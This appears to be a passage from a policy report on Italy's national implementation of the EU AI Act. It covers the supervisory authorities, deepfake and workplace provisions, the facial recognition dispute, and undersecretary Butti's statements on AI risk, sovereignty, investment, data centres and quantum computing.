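The government published Legislative Decree 179/2026 on 8 October, two days before the 12-month deadline, and it came into force on 23 October. The decree expands the law's brief designation of authorities into a system with several supervisors. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) sets out this system article by article.

| Authority | What it supervises | Position |
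|---|---|---|
| AgID | The bodies that certify high-risk systems | Government agency; Butti exercises the prime minister's functions over it |
| ACN | The AI market in general; also Italy's contact point for the EU | Government agency, in Mantovano's field |
| Bank of Italy, Consob (financial markets) and Ivass (insurance) | High-risk systems in banking, finance and insurance | Independent regulators |
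| Garante | Sensitive uses such as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice | Independent authority |

A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan therefore deals with the Bank of Italy, while a company that sells recruitment software deals mainly with ACN. Both must also follow data protection law, which the Garante still enforces. Agcom, the communications regulator, keeps its role under the EU's rules for online platforms.

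Parliament told the government to let the market authority demand information from providers, inspect them remotely or on site without notice, and check real-world tests of high-risk systems. Fines must stay within the limits of the AI Act. For banned practices, the limit is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller firms face the lower of the two.

AgID and ACN jointly run the sandboxes for testing AI systems. They must consult the defence ministry on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry on systems for the courts. The law also required the government to make it easier for universities and research bodies to take part.

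The decree's work provisions go further than the law. Workers must receive information about systems that influence decisions about them, and can ask how much weight AI had in a decision. Disciplinary measures based on unlawful use of AI are void, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* (2026). For example, a warehouse worker disciplined because of an unlawful productivity score could have the measure set aside.

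The decree provides €100 million for teacher training, according to Zazoom's *Il decreto sull'intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026). Parliament had also asked for AI courses in universities and training by professional associations. Another chapter extends trade secret protection to components used in training AI. This is narrower than the comprehensive rules on training data and algorithms that Article 16 of the law gave the government a separate mandate to write.

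### A deepfake of a private person

Suppose a man uses a neighbourhood group chat to share an AI-made video in which a former colleague, Anna, appears to admit to theft. Her employer sees it and dismisses her.

The man has probably committed the offence in Article 612-quater. He spread a falsified video without Anna's consent, it could deceive people about whether it was genuine, and it caused her unjust harm. The offence would not cover an obvious caricature, because it would not deceive people, or a video that he made but never shared.

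Under Italian law, Anna normally has to file a formal complaint, generally within three months. Prosecutors can act without one if the victim is unable to protect themselves because of age or illness, or if the deepfake is connected with a crime that prosecutors must pursue even without a complaint, such as extortion. Anna can also turn to the Garante over the misuse of her image and voice.

Anna can claim damages from the man by joining the criminal trial or by suing separately. The new presumption probably won't help her much, because he used the system privately and so had no duties under the AI Act. She must prove in the usual way that she lost the job because of the video.

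The decree matters more if Anna also sues the company behind the video generator. She could bring the case near her home, ask the court for technical documents, and try to show that the company broke a legal duty, for example by failing to mark the output as artificial. If the presumption covers that duty, the company would have to contest the link between the missing mark and her dismissal. But most video generators are not high-risk systems, so Article 437-bis would rarely apply, and the company might have fewer records to disclose. For most victims, the complaint against the person who posted the video will be more realistic.

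### Objections and replies

Butti defended the law on the day of the final vote, saying that it brought innovation back within the scope of the public interest and directed AI towards growth, rights and the protection of citizens.

AgID and ACN answer to the government, which is itself a large buyer of AI. If a ministry uses a faulty system, an agency under the same prime minister may have to investigate it. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and Butti's own experts had preferred a specialised agency. The practical argument for the two agencies is that they already exist and know the field, whereas a new authority would have needed time, staff and money. Supporters could also point to the limits on their role. In the final debate, one speaker presented the protection of the Garante's and Agcom's powers as an improvement (Senato della Repubblica,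 2025). Decree 179 limits the agencies' role further by putting the Garante in charge of supervising some of the most sensitive uses. This reduces the problem but does not solve it, because ACN still supervises most other systems that public bodies use.

The law must not create new costs for the state, except for €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI trials in the foreign ministry's services. The investment of up to €1 billion in companies comes from an existing venture capital fund and does not pay for inspectors. The €100 million for teachers is substantial funding for training. But the objection that the law is underfunded holds for supervision, because Article 24 requires the authorities to do their new work with existing staff and funds. Unannounced inspections of complex AI systems need specialists, and private companies can pay them more.

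One objection to the law is duplication, since a company now has to read the AI Act, a national law and two decrees. The government's best reply is the clause that rules out new obligations for AI systems and models. That answers the objection for developers, but less well for users. A lawyer, for example, must tell a client about an AI tool, which the Act does not require. The drafting also adds some confusion, because the law gives "AI models" the Act's definition of general-purpose models, then uses both terms as if they might differ.

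The dispute over facial recognition changed the decree's text. In late July 2026, a Commission spokesperson called facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces "a banned practice", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The government answered that Italy would continue to respect EU law. Brothers of Italy and its coalition partner Forza Italia also disagreed with each other for a week before the cabinet approved a compromise on 4 August.

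Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister from Forza Italia, publicly defended the facial recognition decree. "The machine decides nothing," he said, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). He pointed to checks by both prosecutors and judges. The newspaper also listed the absence of a permanent biometric archive and the deletion of images after seven days among the new safeguards.

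Critics doubt that the checks are strong enough. Il Post noted that a judge gives this kind of authorisation in other criminal matters, whereas the prosecutor represents one side of the case. Sisto said that the judge and prosecutor would split the task but did not explain how. The rights group Antigone had warned about the draft in *Atto del Governo n.418*, a note by Bocconetti and Gonnella that treats the subject as a matter of personal liberty and calls for wider consultation with those involved in criminal trials.

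In *AI Act all'italiana*, Padella (2026) argued in July that illegal surveillance already goes unpunished in Italy, so advanced tools without effective judicial control could make a threat to basic rights look legal. The August changes narrowed what police may do, especially with recordings, but better drafting cannot ensure that officers respect those limits. That depends on prosecutors who refuse weak requests and on a Garante with enough staff to check that the police delete the data.

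## Butti on AI risk and technological sovereignty

Much of what Butti has said about the dangers of AI comes from the many interviews in which he defended the national AI law. His statements on technological sovereignty, most of them from late 2025 and 2026, are more concrete because they concern funds, data centres and computers.

### Statements on risk

At a conference on generative AI in May 2023, Butti said that the field needed a balance between human rights and technological development, according to Class Editori's *L'Italia sull'AI coi primi 150 mln*. He has repeated versions of this point ever since.

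His best-known remark on jobs dates from spring 2024, when the cabinet approved the AI bill. "I believe that AI will not wipe out employment," he said at an insurance industry event, as The Conservative's *The Italian Challenge on AI* (2024) reported. He compared AI to the Internet, which some people had wrongly expected to destroy jobs. This argument is weak, because a mistaken forecast about one technology is little evidence about another. Particular occupations can also shrink even if total employment does not fall. The AI law's observatory on jobs makes more sense if AI's effect on employment is still uncertain.

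At another event that year, Butti gave his clearest reason for regulation, saying that it makes sense to start with some constraints when nobody knows where a technology is heading. His argument didn't depend on any particular danger, but according to Marco Alfieri's *Butti* (2024), Nunzia Ciardi, deputy head of the cybersecurity agency ACN, described specific ones at the event, such as AI that writes malicious code and manages whole chains of cyberattacks. Butti added that Europe was better at regulating than at investing and finishing projects.

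In 2025 he sounded confident at first. In a video message to an education event, he called himself an "incurable optimist" and predicted a "fully human future", provided that legal and ethical boundaries protected people without stifling innovation (Fondazione Mondo Digitale, *Technology must remain human*, 2025). In April he said that the AI bill was meant to make sure technology developed with respect for people, not to control it (Espansione TV, *Focus intelligenza artificiale una questione politica*, 2025).

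Butti emphasized the dangers of AI more after the Senate's final vote in September. He told the weekly Panorama that both the potential and the risks of AI were "enormous" (Da Rold, *Butti*, 2025). He was answering critics who saw the law as red tape, so he was also defending the law.

### The harms he names

Deepfakes are the AI risk Butti raises most often. In Astorri's *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), he spoke of the "filth" on deepfake websites and in Facebook groups. He told the Catholic daily Avvenire that the government had considered a round-the-clock task force to act as soon as manipulated content spread. He also said the problem required international agreements, according to Paolo Alfieri's *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* (2025).

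Butti gave a longer list of risks in Roncoroni's *I vantaggi dell'"AI Act"* (2025), published by a local newspaper in Como, his home area. He named deepfake fraud, defamation and the manipulation of evidence as matters for the police and the courts. He also warned firms against putting sensitive information into unprotected systems, and blamed most data security problems on human carelessness. He raised only one large-scale danger, telling Avvenire that new technologies would increasingly affect the balance between democracies and authoritarian states.

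Apart from that, these are harms that one person does to another using AI, and existing institutions can handle them case by case. Searches found no statement by Butti on the most capable models, artificial general intelligence or the loss of human control. He came closest in November 2026, when he said that innovation speeds up further once AI helps design other technology, and that technology often changes faster than people can understand its effects. He presented the faster cycle as good news because it would leave more time for people's problems.

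### Sanctions in October, fewer rules in November

On 24 October 2026, Butti told an audience in Naples that technology needed rules, laws and sanctions, with human dignity at the centre, according to a news agency report in OlbiaNotizie's *Innovazione, Butti* (2026). On 26 November, in Rome, he summed up the government's approach as "fewer rules, more vision". He explained that rules risk becoming obsolete before they are approved, according to the same agency's report in La Provincia Pavese's *Butti*.

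These positions can be compatible. A state can have a few lasting prohibitions with real penalties and leave the technical detail to strategies and guidelines, which are easier to revise. The deepfake offence, for example, applies whichever program produced the video, so it should need little revision as AI changes.

But Butti was describing what the government had already done, and "fewer rules" describes that poorly. Two legislative decrees had taken effect in the two months before his speech, on top of a national law that no EU rule required. In Naples he had boasted that Italy was the first country in Europe with such a law. The phrase fits developers better than professional users of AI, who have new duties.

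Butti's worry about obsolete rules is reasonable, but it is also a reason to revise them quickly. The government's record on this is weak, since its AI strategy has passed the two-year limit for an update.

### What sovereignty means to him

When the EU's member states signed a declaration on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, Butti said sovereignty "does not mean closing itself off from the world". He wanted Europe to be able to choose its own technology, protect its most sensitive data and strengthen critical infrastructure, according to Decode39's *Italy signs the Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*. In June 2026, when scientists, companies and public institutions formed an alliance, he said more bluntly that there was no autonomy without infrastructure and control of key technologies (Licata, 2026, *Sovranità, nasce il Volta Forum*).

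Butti explained his position most fully in a July 2026 interview with Il Sole 24 Ore, *Data centres require energy planning; it is short-sighted to rule out SRMs*, where he spoke of "selective and proportionate sovereignty". He said the market should stay open for ordinary services and that Europe still needed money from large foreign companies. He wanted stricter criteria on security, location, control and continuity of service for strategic assets such as public data, health, defence and energy. He also wanted those systems to work with other suppliers' products, which makes it easier to leave a supplier.

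By October, Butti was calling technological sovereignty "the challenge" in a speech at the Vatican (Mantovani, 2026, *IA e quantum, Butti dal Vaticano*). According to Quotidiano.net's *IA e quantum, il piano del Governo dal Vaticano* (2026), the event's message was that states need to defend their infrastructure and keep people at the centre of decisions.

Selective sovereignty is a realistic aim for a country that cannot produce everything it uses. Its value depends on what the government classes as strategic and how firmly it applies the criteria. So far the AI law only allows public buyers to prefer suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy.

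Some commentators doubt that European governments can achieve much with such declarations. Stefano Epifani, writing in Il Sole 24 Ore, argued that Europe noticed digital sovereignty at about the time it realised it had already compromised it. In his view, the EU spent a decade confusing rules with control over the sources of economic power. Decode39 warned that the push for sovereignty could strengthen Europe more in rhetoric than in practice and complicate cooperation with the United States.

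### The €1 billion and the national champion

Butti's plans for public investment grew quickly. In May 2023 he announced a €150 million start-up fund with the state lender Cassa depositi e prestiti (CDP). A year later CDP's investment arm, CDP Venture Capital, planned to invest €1 billion in AI, including an Italian generative model.

Article 23 of the AI law authorises investments of up to that amount, which CDP Venture Capital manages. The fund mainly buys stakes in companies and does not give grants, so the state shares in their profits and losses. The money is for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms in AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology, telecommunications and related fields, though some can go to larger companies seen as potential "national champions". In Cruciani's *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* (2025), Butti said that experts would assess projects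 case by case and that his department would have an important role in allocating the money. He mentioned two priorities: high-quality datasets that developers can legally use, and the combination of AI with robotics.

The billion is a ceiling. Butti said in 2024 that the government had already "invested" it, although the bill was still before parliament. In his later interviews he gave no figure for what the fund had paid out.

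The opposition criticised the sum as too small. Antonio Nicita, a Democratic Party senator, told Avvenire that a single billion for such a broad field showed how little the government believed in AI and in the "digital sovereignty" that the majority advertised. Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement called the comparison with France and Germany "disastrous".

Butti had already partly agreed with them. He said in 2024 that €1 billion was clearly "not enough", although he claimed that it put Italy among Europe's leaders in public funding. He wanted to add private money, probably through a foundation, to help Italian companies do their research, production and sales in Italy instead of moving abroad. In October 2025 he also mentioned a guarantee fund for AI companies. In such a scheme, the state covers part of a lender's loss if the borrower cannot pay, so banks lend more readily.

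He is right that public money alone will not be enough. On the day of the Senate's final vote, Microsoft's plan to invest $30 billion in AI in the United Kingdom became public. That is about 26 times the Italian ceiling. The Italian sum could support many small firms with specialised products, but it is hard to see how it could do that across half a dozen fields and also create a champion able to train the largest models.

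The gap in models is European as well as Italian. Mario Draghi, the former prime minister, said in September 2025 that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. In 2026 the European Commission was negotiating with the American company Anthropic over access to advanced models such as Mythos, according to EU sources cited by Il Sole 24 Ore. If the whole EU has to ask a foreign company for access, an Italian champion would not end Italy's dependence for many years.

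### The public cloud and the data agency

Italy's public bodies can keep their data in the National Strategic Hub (PSN), a shared cloud set up by the state. Butti calls it the "safe" for the country's data. In July 2026 the telecoms company TIM owned 45% of it and CDP Equity, part of the state lender's group, owned 20%. Poste Italiane, the postal company, was trying to buy TIM and could have ended up with a majority. Butti expected benefits from such a change because Poste has long-term industrial capacity and offices all over the country.

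Italian ownership of the data centres determines who controls them, but not who makes the software. *Sovranità tecnologica*, a July 2026 article in MicroMega, points out that most public administrations would struggle to operate without systems from companies such as Microsoft and Google, which license their products but keep ownership of them. It also reports that European organisations hold only 2.8% of the world's AI patents.

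Butti accepts that the hub is not enough. In June 2026 he said the government was working on a "data agency" to improve the quality of public data and so guarantee sovereignty, as Quotidiano.net reported in *Tech, sottosegretario Butti* (2026). He did not explain its powers, budget or start date. Better data would help Italian developers, since a model trained on incomplete hospital records gives poor results wherever it is hosted. But AgID, ACN and the Garante already share responsibility for public data, and a fourth body would need a clearly separate role.

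At the European level, Butti is promoting a "federated" cloud, in which providers in several countries connect their services under common rules, so that no single company has to be as large as the American giants. Italy is pursuing this through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets member states run joint projects, and is the consortium's executive vice-chair. In a July speech to managers, which OlbiaNotizie also carried, Butti presented the project as a response to demand from business. He admitted that Italian companies still found it harder to adopt AI than American and Chinese companies did.

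### Three classes of data centre

Butti's most detailed proposal concerns data centres. In September 2025 he welcomed large companies' investments in them as proof that Italy was attractive again. By November 2026 he wanted this investment to be more orderly. In an interview with il Giornale (*Alessio Butti*, 2026), he said that requests to connect to the electricity grid had risen from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 100 in August 2026. Italy's peak demand for electricity is around 60 gigawatts, so developers cannot build all of these projects. Many requests are probably speculative, but they can still block grid capacity that serious projects need.

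He proposed sorting data centres by what they do:

- **Class A** provides everyday services, such as email, general cloud storage and streaming.
- **Class B** runs AI models that someone has already trained. His examples were a hospital that analyses X-rays while keeping control of its data, and a factory that detects defects on the production line.
- **Class C** can train large models and handle the most advanced supercomputing. Butti wants Italy to grow here, so that its companies and researchers can develop models of their own.

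Before giving permission, the authorities would ask what a data centre will compute, who will control the data and how much capacity it will reserve for Italian research. They would also ask about jobs, cooling and heat reuse. Companies that reserve grid capacity would have to meet verifiable deadlines or lose it. Butti did not want purely commercial content to take electricity from health care, security and transport.

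The deadlines are probably the strongest part of the plan, because a grid operator can easily see whether a company has started building. The classes are harder to apply. Butti noted that one centre can do all three jobs, and a company could also promise research and later switch to streaming. The plan would therefore require checks on how the servers are used years after the permit, but Butti did not say who would do them.

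He also wants to spread data centres beyond Milan, the fastest-growing market. He named Calabria, Campania, Sardinia's Sulcis area and Sicily, where undersea cables land at Palermo and Catania. He said companies could reuse abandoned sites in former industrial areas, and the government should reassure mayors and residents with clear data. Energy remains the main obstacle. Butti is working on this with Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, the environment and energy minister, and considers it "short-sighted" to exclude small nuclear reactors. He described the reactors as a prospect that still needs technical and regulatory work, so they could not relieve the grid soon.

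None of this is law yet. The Chamber passed a data centre bill in February 2026, and in November the Senate was still examining it. The bill leaves the detailed rules to the government, which will have to set them by decree after parliament has finished. The three classes are Butti's proposal for those rules.

Even a successful Class C would run largely on foreign hardware. Draghi said that each of the AI "gigafactories" planned in Europe would contain more than 100,000 advanced graphics processors, a market dominated by the American company Nvidia. Sipotra's *Dal modello alla fabbrica* (2026), an analysis of Italian industry, treats a new Nvidia chip as a sign that more AI processing will move from data centres into factories, vehicles and energy networks. Italian manufacturers could then rely on the same foreign supplier for their machines as for their cloud services. Butti's classes help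 decide who gets electricity, but they do not address this dependence on foreign hardware.

### The quantum plans

Butti sees a better chance for Italy in quantum computing, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers too long. In a June 2026 headline, the news agency ANSA summarised his view that Italy would have to catch up in AI but could be a leading player in quantum computing.

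The government approved a national quantum strategy in July 2025. Several ministries and ACN took part, according to a press release carried by Key4biz (2025). The strategy aims to strengthen research and infrastructure, help start-ups and industrial supply chains, and train specialists. Il Riformista's *L'Italia è già entrata nella competizione quantistica* (2026) credits it with bringing science, security and industrial policy into a single framework. In Naples, Butti wrongly called Italy's government the first in Europe with a quantum strategy; France launched one in 2021.

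Butti was more candid about the Italian system's weaknesses in a January 2026 interview with Cimmarusti (2026), *Dopo il Pnrr servono finanziamenti più stabili*. He called the system too fragmented and said it had few start-ups. The universities ministry had spent €229 million on quantum technology from 2021 to 2024, mostly from the EU-financed recovery plan. Butti wanted to replace that money with multi-year national and EU funding, but he did not give an amount. He also wanted start-ups to have access to quantum hardware and simulators, since they cannot compete without testing their work.

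Two projects would provide the infrastructure. Butti and the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, announced a national centre named after the physicist Alessandro Volta, which three universities have committed to join, according to 9colonne's *Innovation Italy launches national quantum technology hub*. Q-ARCA, also planned with the defence ministry, would combine supercomputing, AI and quantum computing on one publicly controlled platform. It would be open to researchers and companies, with uses in health care, energy and defence. Q-ARCA comes closest to what Butti means by sovereignty, because the state would decide who uses the machines and for what.

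The Q-Alliance depends more on foreign companies. Butti says the government founded it, but according to Decode39 it is based on an agreement between two North American quantum companies, IonQ and D-Wave, and will involve up to 100 researchers. In September 2026 he led an Italian delegation to New York, North Carolina and Washington. Formiche's *Così l'Italia spinge il legame quantistico con gli Usa* (2026) reported on his visit to New York with IonQ, and il Giornale's *Dal quantum al 6G, la missione di Butti negli Stati Uniti* (2026) described the trip's aim as turning the technological alliance with the United States into investment and business opportunities.

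Selective sovereignty allows for foreign partners, and Italy may learn faster by working with companies that already build quantum computers. But Butti wants national capabilities in strategic fields, including quantum technology. Whether the partnership builds them depends mostly on whether its terms give Italian researchers and firms rights to the technology or only time on the partners' computers.
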